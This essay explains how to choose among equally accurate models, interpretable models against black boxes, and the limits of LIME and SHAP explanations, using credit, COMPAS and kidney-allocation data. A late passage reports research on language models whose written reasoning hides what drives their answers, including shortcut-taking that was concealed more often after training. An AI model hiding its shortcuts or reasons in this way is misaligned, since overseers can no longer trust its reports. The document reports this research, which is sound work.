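The US credit-scoring company FICO released a dataset for a 2018 competition on explaining black-box models. The task is to predict whether people defaulted from 23 features of their credit histories. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compare seven kinds of model on these data. The least accurate, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), was right 69.7% of the time. The most accurate, at 73.8%, was an additive model that combines several small scorecards in a way a person can follow. The other five, including an eight-layer neural network, fell between 72.0% and 73.1%. Each model's accuracy varied by around two points across ten test samples, so most of the differences between models are too small to mean much.

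The researchers also measured how much four of the models relied on each of three features. They shuffled a feature's values among the borrowers, so that it no longer carried any information, and recorded how much the model's error grew.

| | Accuracy | Outside risk estimate shuffled | Recent credit enquiries shuffled | Share of credit limit in use shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | +18% | +1% | +3% |
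| Support vector machine | 72.7% | +15% | +1% | +12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Additive scorecards | 73.8% | +1% | +8% | 0% |

Logistic regression relied heavily on the share of their credit limit that people were using, a feature that made no difference to the additive scorecards. A lender could therefore accurately explain its model to a rejected applicant and still be wrong to suggest that every good model would rely on the same features.

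Rudin and colleagues also found a single decision tree with seven end points that was right about 72% of the time. It makes each prediction after at most six yes-or-no questions, and their software took 8.1 seconds to find it. If the lender accepts a margin of two percentage points, the tree is in the Rashomon set, along with every model in the comparison except the random forest. Noisy outcomes such as loan default tend to produce large Rashomon sets, which often include simple models.

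### Choosing from a list

Most learning algorithms return one model. A loan officer who spots a flaw in it has to ask the developer to add a requirement and retrain, possibly many times. Rudin and colleagues propose listing all the good models first and letting people choose among them.

TreeFARMS was the first algorithm to list all the near-best models in a useful class, decision trees. It scores each tree by its error plus a penalty for size, and returns every tree whose score is within a set margin of the best. Checking every possible tree would take too long, so this kind of search discards a whole family of trees once it can prove that none will score well enough. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) compares TreeFARMS with four methods that collect good trees by sampling, and finds that only TreeFARMS is guaranteed to find every tree within the margin.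 Similar algorithms exist for additive models and for the points-based scorecards common in medicine and criminal justice.

For the COMPAS data, TreeFARMS produced a list of 1,365 trees, which users can browse in a visual tool called TimberTrek. Producing such a list takes minutes on most problems of reasonable size. A court could discard any tree that gives a lower risk to people with more past convictions, then sort the rest by the difference in recall between groups, without training anything again.

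The list covers only the class of models the algorithm searched, so a better model of another kind could be missing. The list may also be very short. On a dataset of votes in the US Congress, TreeFARMS found only one tree within the margin. In other cases, adding a second criterion still leaves too many candidates. Among linear models within one percentage point of the best accuracy on the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues looked for those with the smallest gap in accuracy between African-American defendants and others. They found 102 models within one point of the smallest gap.

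### When the choice of model decides a person's case

Marx and colleagues measured how often equally good models conflict, using two quantities:

- Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the Rashomon set contradicts the model in use.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer replaced the model in use with a single other model from the set.

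They examined eight datasets on new arrests and missed court dates, using linear models and a margin of one percentage point. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. On COMPAS records of arrests for any crime, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. The original model predicted that one defendant would be arrested again, but they found a second model with the same error rate that predicted no new arrest.

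Ambiguity may also affect some groups more than others. When the target was a new arrest for violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for White defendants.

These are worst-case figures, because a person counts as ambiguous if even one model gives them a different prediction, including a model that developers would be unlikely to build. When Marx and colleagues instead trained 1,100 models with standard software, ambiguity on the COMPAS data was 10% and discrepancy was 7%. These smaller figures come from a narrower search, which can show that some predictions conflict but can't rule out other conflicts.

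Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, asked how often ordinary retraining changes a prediction. They drew 101 random samples from the same COMPAS training records and trained a random forest on each. For every defendant in the test set, they then calculated the chance that two of these models, picked at random, would agree:

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)],

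where *B* is the number of models and *B*₀ and *B*₁ are the numbers predicting each outcome. Unanimous models give 1, and a split of 50 to 51 gives about 0.5. About half of the defendants scored below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. Nearly a quarter scored about 0.5, so the prediction for them was close to a coin flip. Self-consistency was almost the same across racial groups.

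A tiny change in a score can flip a prediction. If a court flags everyone at or above 50%, a defendant whose estimated risk is 49% under one model and 51% under another counts as a conflict, although the two estimates are nearly equal. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) therefore adapts both measures to risk scores, counting only people whose estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount, such as ten percentage points.

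Any rule with a threshold will have borderline cases, and replacing one model with an equally accurate one changes who bears the mistakes without reducing their total number. Still, a defendant whom half the models would have released has a reasonable complaint if the court presents the score as a firm finding about them. Marx and colleagues suggest that developers report conflicts between the models' predictions alongside test error, and that decision-makers consider giving people with conflicting predictions the favourable one. Where conflicts are widespread, decision-makers may decide not to use a model.

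Cooper and colleagues propose letting many models vote and making no prediction when the vote is too close. On a census dataset used to predict high incomes, a typical single random forest was wrong 17% of the time. The voting method was wrong about 8% of the time on the people it made predictions for, and would have been wrong for nearly 40% of the people it set aside. The drawback is that, with a minimum self-consistency of 0.75, random forests would make no prediction for almost half of the COMPAS defendants. A judge would have to decide those cases without a score, and might be no more consistent than the models.

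In the voting experiments, differences in error rates between groups varied greatly from one retrained model to another, and on most datasets they became small once the models voted together. A gap found in one model may therefore be partly due to chance in training. This doesn't overturn ProPublica's findings about COMPAS, because Cooper and colleagues tested models they had trained themselves, not the score that Broward County's courts used.

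### Should developers have to look for a fairer model?

If equally accurate models treat groups differently, a developer could try several and keep the fairest. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that US law should require this for models used in employment, housing and credit. The argument builds on the doctrine of disparate impact, which can make a practice illegal if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. A case has three stages. First, the person suing shows that, for example, a lender's model approves fewer Black applicants. The lender then has to show that the model serves a legitimate business need. If the lender does so, the person suing can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the same need with less disparity.

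Black, Koepke and colleagues object to leaving the search to the person suing, who usually lacks the data, money and expertise for it. Developers already train and compare many models to find an accurate one, so comparing approval rates at the same time adds little work. They also argue that a lender can hardly defend a model as necessary if it would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity with reasonable effort. They would therefore require the lender to show that it made a reasonable search before using the model.

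Some evidence suggests that such models are easy to find. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly retrained standard models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. The gap in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20% from the fairest model to the least fair, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. In most cases, choosing the model with the smallest gap would have reduced accuracy very little. The main exception was random forests on mortgage data, where it might have reduced accuracy by about 5%.

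The online lender Upstart tested the idea in practice when it agreed to let an independent monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, examine its lending model. The monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants than for White applicants, then searched for alternatives by trying different combinations of input features and adjusting the training settings. According to Relman Colfax, by September 2022 it had identified an alternative that would probably have been viable, but Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis.

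The monitor later proposed a less discriminatory model, which Upstart rejected as too damaging to accuracy. Upstart offered an alternative, but the monitor did not validate the company's claims about it, and the two sides couldn't agree on which models were accurate enough. Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* (2024) reports that Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations.

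### What a search can and cannot establish

A model may look fairest among 100 only by chance on the data used to compare them. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested for this by choosing the model with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of records and measuring its gap again on another. On the second set of census income data, the chosen models had gaps 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average candidate, depending on the type of model. The chosen random forests were also slightly better at the prediction task, while the chosen logistic regression models were slightly worse.

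On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the initial gap was already tiny, none of the reductions was statistically significant. The model chosen from 100 candidates had the smallest gap on new records only 0.4% to 1.8% of the time, compared with about 1% for a model picked at random.

Even a developer who searches honestly can therefore reject a model that later proves fairer. Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be a mistake to penalise developers for considering and rejecting such a model. Courts also need to be careful with alternatives built after the fact. A person suing a lender, if given enough freedom, could write a rule that approves exactly those past borrowers who repaid, along with every recent applicant. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old records and show no disparity on the new ones, but no lender could use it. Laufer and colleagues therefore think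 a court should ask how an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform on future applicants.

A developer also needs to know when to stop. Hays and colleagues treat this as a comparison of costs and benefits, in which training another model is worthwhile only if

expected reduction in the gap > cost of training a model / value of reducing the gap by one unit.

The expected reduction in the gap is the chance that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. Suppose a lender has trained 99 models in the same way. Before any results are known, the 100th has a one in 100 chance of being the best. If the smallest gap so far is eight percentage points, the next model can't improve on it by more than eight points, so the expected reduction is at most about 0.08 points. The actual method uses a more cautious estimate of the chance, because the lender's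 first 99 models may have been unusually poor.

In the experiments, the expected gain from training another model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than ten. Training cost about $0.00004 per model. Real lenders may have hundreds of thousands of records and thousands of features, so each model would cost more to train and retraining would probably change the results less. The stopping rule also covers only one way of generating models, so a lender that has stopped retraining might still find a fairer model by collecting different data or changing the target.

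Proving that no fairer model exists is harder. Laufer and colleagues show that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. But they also show that a developer with full information about the population could efficiently get as close to the minimum level of discrimination as it liked. If the law asked only for significantly fairer alternatives, the difficulty of finding the fairest one would be a weak excuse. For linear models, Laufer and colleagues describe a method by Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun that searches a fixed dataset while limiting both kinds of error. Its results apply only to that dataset and to linear models, so they can't rule out a fairer model of another type.

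Laufer and colleagues prove that differences in base rates make some disparity unavoidable only for very accurate models. In the earlier example of 1,000 loan applicants, a perfect model would approve 460 people in group A and 440 in group B. Rejecting 20 creditworthy people in group A would equalise the approval rates and still leave 98% of decisions correct. The lender's actual model was right 90% of the time, so the lender couldn't argue that base rates alone rule out an equally accurate model with no gap in approval rates. It might still be unable to find one, because reaching 98% in this way requires knowing in advance who will repay.

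### How close is close enough?

The size of the margin, ε, often determines whether a fairer model counts as an alternative. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 lawyers, engineers, regulators and outside specialists for *The Fair Lending Model* about how US lenders search for fairer models. Most described removing one input feature at a time and retraining, which several considered inadequate for complex models. A few described building thousands of candidates and choosing the fairest whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the best. Other lenders accepted no loss of performance, and one participant recalled modellers arguing that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful.

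Lenders also make the search harder by withholding race and ethnicity data from the people who build their models, because they fear that using it would itself count as discrimination. One engineer said colleagues were told to change a model but were not allowed to see the analysis that had found the problem. Participants said regulators' examinations did more than lawsuits to make lenders search, though the US consumer-finance regulator has since removed disparate impact from its main lending rule.

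A lender that refuses any loss of accuracy may be demanding more precision than its tests can provide. With 1,000 test cases, chance can easily move a measured accuracy of 90% by a percentage point in either direction. Comparing two models on the same cases reduces this uncertainty, and large lenders have far more data, so they can detect smaller differences. A small real difference can also cost a large lender a lot of money, but the lender should be able to estimate that cost instead of treating any drop in accuracy as decisive.

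One participant pointed out that a lender may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet refuse a similar loss to reduce a disparity. One practical reason may be that retraining takes time and money, whereas choosing the more accurate of two finished models costs nothing extra. If a lender sets the largest accuracy loss it will accept before it compares models, and records the reason, it at least can't lower that limit later to exclude a fairer model.

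## Must a model that people can understand be less accurate?

If a Rashomon set contains a model that people can understand, a developer can choose it and lose almost no accuracy. The tree with seven end points for FICO's credit data is one example. Rudin thinks such models are usually available for high-stakes decisions, and calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Newer benchmarks support her view for the black-box models available when she wrote, but less strongly for today's best ones.

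### Three interpretable forms

Suppose a lender wants to estimate an applicant's risk of default. The applicant missed a payment last year, owes 45% of a year's income, and has held the same job for six years.

A sparse decision tree sorts people with a few yes-or-no questions. The lender's tree might have two:

1. Has the applicant missed a payment in the past year? If not, the risk is 4%.
2. If so, do the applicant's debts exceed 40% of income? If not, the risk is 15%. If they do, it is 35%.

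Each percentage is the default rate among past borrowers who gave the same answers, so this applicant's risk is 35%. The applicant's job doesn't affect this figure because neither question is about it.

Most software builds a decision tree greedily, choosing the best first question, then the best question to follow it, and so on. This can miss useful combinations of features. If default is common only among people who have exactly one of two features, asking about either feature alone may not help, so a greedy algorithm may use neither. Newer algorithms search for the best tree as a whole. According to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), these trees are smaller than greedy ones and about as accurate.

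A points-based score gives each fact a whole number of points:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | 2 |
| Debts above 40% of income | 1 |
| Less than two years in current job | 1 |

A second table turns the total into a risk: 3% for no points, 7% for one, 17% for two, 35% for three and 60% for four. The applicant has three points, so the risk is again 35%. A loan officer can do this on paper, but the score treats debts of 41% and 90% of income alike.

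An additive model replaces the points with a curve for each feature:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ).

Here *p* is the risk, β is a constant, and each *f* is a curve that converts one feature into a contribution. The logarithm on the left ensures that any total corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1. If β is −3.6 and the applicant's contributions are 1.9 for the missed payment, 1.3 for debt and −0.2 for the job, the total is −0.6, or a risk of 35%. In a linear model such as logistic regression, every curve is a straight line, but an additive model can learn that debt hardly matters below 30% of income and matters a great deal above 50%.

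The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used additive model. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how it learns its curves from small decision trees. The algorithm takes the features in turn and fits each tree to the errors that remain. Each tree uses one feature, so the algorithm can add up all the trees for a feature such as debt and plot them as a single curve. It can then add a few interactions, which are terms that depend on two features together. For example, a missed payment might add more risk for someone deep in debt. The readable model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to pneumonia patients was of this type.

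Some of these forms are easier to understand than others. Anyone can work through the two-question tree. With 30 curves, a doctor or loan officer can check each one separately, but nobody can combine them all in their head. Rudin describes a spectrum from models whose features people can grasp jointly to models with only light restrictions, and notes that people can handle only about five to nine items at once. An EBM with many features is therefore interpretable in a weaker sense than a short scorecard.

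### The case against a trade-off

Rudin's argument applies mainly to tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age, income or number of past convictions. She says that when such data are carefully prepared, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often predict no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. She criticises a well-known diagram from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The diagram has no units on its axes and was not based on data.

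Rudin also objects to comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset, because real projects go through several rounds of training, and a developer who understands the model can find and fix mistakes in the data between rounds. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance much more, and the most accurate final models were sparse ones with meaningful features.

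COMPAS is her main example from criminal justice. It uses more than 130 inputs, yet three if-then rules based on age and past crimes predict new arrests about as accurately. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported a similar result in 2018, using the Broward County records. A linear model with two features, age and number of previous convictions, was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also tried a more flexible model with seven features, and it did no better. This suggests that the simple model matched COMPAS because these records contain little more for a complex model to find, and not just because COMPAS is a poor model.

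Lesia Semenova, working with Rudin and others, has offered a theory of why simple models do so well. Suppose every complex model has a simple model close to it, one that makes nearly the same predictions. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a complex model and everything close to it, it also contains that simple model. Semenova and her colleagues later argued that noisy outcomes tend to enlarge the set.

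A short calculation shows one way this can happen. If chance reverses a share *q* of the outcomes, a model that would have been wrong at rate *e* is now wrong at rate

q + (1 − 2q)e.

Suppose a complex model is wrong 5% of the time and a simple one 9%. If chance reverses 30% of the outcomes, their error rates rise to 32% and 33.6%. The gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 1.6, so a developer who would accept two points more error can use the simple model. Such noise also makes it easier for a complex model to fit quirks of the training records, which can reduce its advantage further.

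Loan defaults and new arrests depend heavily on unforeseeable events, so the theory fits these examples well. However, it does not guarantee that every noisy problem has a good simple model. The developer still has to look for one, and a gap of 1.6 points may matter.

### What the current benchmarks show

Since Rudin wrote, researchers have developed tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks that learn to predict from tables by training on huge numbers of them, many or all artificial. A lender gives the trained network its past loans and a new application, and the network returns a prediction without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one with 220 million adjustable numbers that accepts up to a million rows. Each prediction depends on the network's adjustable numbers and on the past loans supplied, so the lender has no short formula to read.

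The benchmark *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on 51 real datasets selected from 1,053. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) published TabArena's full rankings as of October 2026. The table shows the best-scoring version of each method, except for the random forest, where it shows the default version used to set the scale.

| | Place out of 99 | Elo | Average gap to the best method | Illustrative AUC |
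|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1 | 1,957 | 4.4% | 0.900 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 4 | 1,859 | 7.6% | 0.897 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 25 | 1,411 | 17.1% | 0.885 |
| EBM | 58 | 1,254 | 20.6% | 0.880 |
| Random forest | 92 | 1,000 | 28.0% | 0.868 |
| Linear model | 94 | 988 | 33.8% | 0.856 |

Elo is a rating system from chess. A method with a 400-point lead should win about ten times for every loss, and Kumo-Tabular's lead over the EBM means it should win on about 98% of datasets. But Elo doesn't measure the size of a win, so a method that always wins by 0.001 of AUC gets the same rating as one that always wins by 0.1.

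The fourth column gives the average percentage by which the best method on each dataset reduces a method's error. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. The last column shows what these averages would mean on a dataset where the EBM had an AUC of 0.880. The best method's error would be 20.6% lower, or about 0.095 instead of 0.120, which is an AUC of 0.905. Actual gaps vary from one dataset to another.

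By this estimate, the EBM is only about half a point of AUC behind LightGBM, a leading example of the black boxes Rudin was writing about, and about two points behind the leading foundation model. A linear model is more than four points behind. Much of the accuracy loss that people attribute to interpretability may therefore come from fitting straight lines to curved relationships.

Erickson and colleagues tested the datasets as they found them, and they acknowledge that better features could improve the results and change the ranking. Their study therefore leaves Rudin's point about repeated rounds of work unanswered. This doesn't prove her right, since a foundation model would also benefit from better features and corrected data.

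BeyondArena is a harder benchmark of 142 datasets. Some of its tests use later records than the training data, or records from a new place such as another hospital. Foundation models lead there too. The best linear model came 37th of 41 methods, with an average gap of 29.0% compared with 7.8% for the leader, even though simple models might be expected to cope better with unfamiliar conditions. The rankings do not include an EBM, so they don't show how well additive models would do.

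### Two smaller comparisons

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) compared black boxes with simpler models on eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The average AUC was 0.917 for four kinds of black box, 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear one. Out of 1,000 pairs of people, one with the outcome and one without, the black boxes would correctly rank about 17 more pairs than the additive model.

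Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions, which their additive model could not represent, so an EBM with a few interactions might close some of it. But the gap to the best available model could be wider, because 0.917 is the average of the four black boxes and none of them was a foundation model.

Billa and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 16 interpretable methods and 216 datasets, but did not test any black boxes. Their results therefore can't show whether interpretable models are less accurate than black boxes, though they can help a developer choose among interpretable models. For predicting quantities, such as a price, EBMs did best, along with symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method was consistently best. The size of the dataset, the balance of outcomes and other measurable characteristics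 did not reliably predict which method would do best, so a lender would have to try several.

### What a point of accuracy meant for kidneys

In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys that US surgeons recovered from deceased donors went unused. Staff normally offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and some kidneys deteriorate before anyone accepts them. Offering a kidney out of order can place it faster, but it bypasses patients higher on the list. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) built models to predict which kidneys would not be accepted within the first 100 offers.

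On 21,574 test kidneys, a single decision tree was right 78.8% of the time, and XGBoost, a black box made of boosted trees, was right 81.5% of the time. Pollack and colleagues also combined the tree with 80 rules taken from a random forest. Their system acts on a rule only when the evidence clearly favours one choice. It passes the remaining 6.5% of kidneys to XGBoost, which stands in for human review. The combined system was right 80.2% of the time.

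The rules lost most of their accuracy on a small share of the kidneys:

| | Share of kidneys | Accuracy of rules | Accuracy of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and forest rules agree | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the tree gives a clear answer | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the forest rules give a clear answer | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| No clear answer, or conflicting answers | 6.5% | — | 70.4% |

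An agency could therefore use the rules for the four-fifths of kidneys on which they agree, losing almost no accuracy, and send the rest to a person or a black-box model.

The overall gap of 1.3 points is more serious than it looks. The test set included 2,738 kidneys of reasonable quality that had gone unused. XGBoost would have flagged 2,079 of them for faster placement, 159 more than the combined system's 1,920. A flag does not guarantee a transplant, but each of those 159 kidneys might have gone to a patient.

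Experts could also review the 113 rules behind the system's recommendations instead of thousands of separate predictions, an advantage that the accuracy figures do not capture. In an exploratory test, Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare the rules with medical literature. The agent recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury. Hospitals had often turned down kidneys from such donors, but recent studies suggest that the injury need not shorten the life of a transplant. A model that predicts those refusals perfectly could help perpetuate them. Doctors would need to check the agent's conclusions before anyone changed a rule.

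### Images and free text

Simple models work on tables because each column means the same thing in every row, but what a pixel represents changes from image to image. The top left pixel may show bone in one X-ray and background in the next, so a scorecard that assigns points to pixels would be useless. For most image tasks, and for text whose meaning depends on context, no simple model of the raw data comes close to the accuracy of a large neural network.

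Developers can convert images and text into columns, but the usual method produces columns that are hard to understand. MulTaBench is a benchmark of 40 tables that include pictures or free text. For methods that cannot process these directly, a pretrained network turns each picture or passage into a list of numbers, which the benchmark then reduces to 30 numbers. Even a linear model of those numbers would be hard to interpret, because none of them has a name. Prior Labs reports that its models beat every method in the benchmark's published results.

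Another approach is to have the network base its predictions on concepts that people already use, as in the concept bottleneck models that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020. To grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, one part of the model estimates named features, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. A second part predicts the grade from those estimates alone. If the model has mistaken a shadow for a bone spur, a doctor can correct that estimate and see how the grade changes. In the team's tests, these models were about as accurate as an ordinary network at grading the X-rays but somewhat less accurate at identifying birds.

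The part that finds the bone spurs is still a black box, and someone has to label the concepts in thousands of training images. The estimates can also carry hidden information. A score of 0.62 for bone spurs may partly encode something else in the X-ray that helps predict the grade, and the doctor would then misread it.

Rudin helped to develop a different design, which compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures. It might identify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head resembles the head of one in a training picture. She argues that designs like this can make image models somewhat easier to interpret without making them less accurate. But a person who sees that the model has matched two heads may not know whether it matched their colour, shape or texture.

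### When is the gap worth accepting?

The importance of a small accuracy gap depends on how many decisions it affects and how serious each mistake is. For a lender with a million applicants, one percentage point of narrow accuracy is 10,000 decisions. For a clinic with 200 patients a year, it is two decisions, a difference the clinic probably could not measure. Other problems can also be much larger than the gap between models. When outside researchers tested Epic's first sepsis model, its AUC fell short of the reported figure by about ten times the gap that Selbæk and Hammer found between black boxes and an additive model.

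A complex model may also lose accuracy when staff use it. Rudin points out that people type the answers to the COMPAS questionnaire by hand. If each of 130 answers has a 1% chance of being typed wrong, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. Not every mistake would change the score, but people have far fewer chances to make one when a model has only two or three inputs.

Interpretable models usually take more skilled work, because someone who knows the field has to construct meaningful features and check the curves or rules. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce very sparse models take significantly longer to train. A foundation model can make predictions from a new table almost immediately. A small agency with a week and no expert may well get better accuracy from this kind of black box, even if a specialist team could match it with a scorecard.

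Rudin notes that companies also have a commercial incentive to avoid interpretable models, since they can charge for each prediction from a secret model but would struggle to sell three rules that any court could copy. She also says that researchers now learn deep learning and not interpretable modelling, and that standard software offers little help with interpretable modelling. If few people try to build good interpretable models, the absence of such models from the market is weak evidence that they can't exist.

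A black box can also help build the interpretable model. Rudin accepts using one to find out how much accuracy is achievable. Jia and colleagues used a version of TabPFN to identify which interactions mattered, then added four of them to an EBM. On small datasets where the task was to predict a quantity, the EBM's average rank among six methods was 2.26. TabPFN came first with 1.63, while XGBoost averaged 3.30 and linear regression 4.33. If an accuracy gap remains, a developer can look at the cases where the two models disagree and ask an expert whether the black box is relying on a real pattern or an error in the records.

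## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

In experiments, people who see an explanation often accept more of a model's advice, but they are seldom better at rejecting wrong advice. A lender might keep a black box because it is more accurate than any interpretable model the lender could build, and attach a post-hoc explanation to each prediction. There is little experimental evidence that this would lead loan officers to overrule the model when its reasons are bad. Developers have had more success using explanations to look for faults before anyone relies on the model.

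### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME and SHAP are two of the most popular explanation methods. Both can explain any model because they need only its predictions.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to a black box's predictions around one case. For a refused loan applicant, the software does the following:

1. It creates thousands of variations on the applicant, each with some facts changed, such as lower debts or no missed payment.
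2. It runs the black box on every variation.
3. It gives more weight to variations that are closer to the real applicant.
4. It fits a weighted sum of a few features to the black box's predictions.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. The software chooses them to make this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]².

Here *z* is a variation, f(z) is the black box's prediction for it, g(z) is the simple model's prediction, and π(z) is larger for variations closer to the applicant. The method relies on a short stretch of a curve being almost straight. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some black boxes' predictions curve sharply even close to the applicant, so no weighted sum will match them. They suggest measuring the mismatch and showing it to the user.

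SHAP starts from the difference between a person's prediction and the average prediction, and divides it among the features. Suppose a lender's model gives these risks of default, depending on what it knows about an applicant:

| Facts known | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Missed payment | 20% |
| High debts | 14% |
| Both | 35% |

If the missed payment is counted first, it adds 10 percentage points and the high debts then add 15. If the debts are counted first, they add 4 points and the missed payment then adds 21. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so the missed payment gets (10 + 21) / 2 = 15.5 points and the debts get (15 + 4) / 2 = 9.5. These add up to 25 points, the difference between this applicant's risk and the average.

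The averaging rule comes from game theory, where it divides winnings among cooperating players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that it is the only rule that meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination.

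FICO's 23 credit features have over eight million combinations, so software usually estimates the averages from a random sample. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that running the software twice can produce two different lists of important features. Most models also can't make a prediction when facts are missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from other people's records. It often treats the features as independent, so the model may end up scoring impossible people, such as a 20-year-old who has spent 25 years in the same job.

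### Why explanations can mislead

A SHAP explanation depends on the people with whom the software compares the applicant. For a model that adds up weighted, independent features, each contribution is

weight × (applicant's value − average value in the comparison group).

Suppose a model adds 0.4 points of risk for each percentage point of debt relative to income, and an applicant's debts are 45% of income. Compared with all applicants, whose debts average 30%, the applicant's debts contribute 0.4 × (45 − 30) = +6 points. Compared with recently refused applicants, whose debts average 55%, they contribute 0.4 × (45 − 55) = −4 points. Both calculations are correct, but the same debts count against the applicant in the first explanation and in the applicant's favour in the second.

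Practitioners often run into such conflicts. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, and 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a refused loan for which a past bankruptcy was a reason to refuse in one explanation and to approve in another. The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

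Conflicting explanations aren't necessarily wrong, because different explanation methods measure different things. Ribeiro and colleagues found that one method, LIME, identified more than 90% of the features that mattered in models simple enough to check. But this check isn't possible for the black-box models that most need explaining.

The freedom to choose among explanations is most troubling when the person choosing has an interest in the result. A lender, for example, wants an accurate model and explanations that refused applicants can't dispute. According to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), the lender can influence the explanations through its choice of method, settings and comparison data, and through the exact shape of the model, none of which requires it to say anything false.

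Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can build a model that detects the artificial cases LIME and SHAP create. A dishonest lender could use such a model to make decisions about real people based on race but score the artificial cases on a harmless feature, so race may not appear in the explanation.

Language models raise a similar problem when they write out their reasoning before answering (called chain of thought). Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes between plausible reasoning, which makes sense to a reader, and faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning rarely mentioned the pattern. Training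 can make written reasoning less faithful. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Readers can therefore use written reasoning to find some of a model's bad reasons, but not to rule them out.

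### Seeing the whole model

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help people catch errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a model simple enough to show in full. In the first of its four experiments, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a model that added up weighted features. The model used either two features or eight, and some people could see the weights while others saw only the predictions. Everyone who had the model's help saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed.

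People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box followed theirs. On average, people would have done better by copying the model.

One experiment tested error-catching with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom without accounting for the odd layout, so its price was far too high. People who could see the $350,000 weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 people and prices typical of the whole country.

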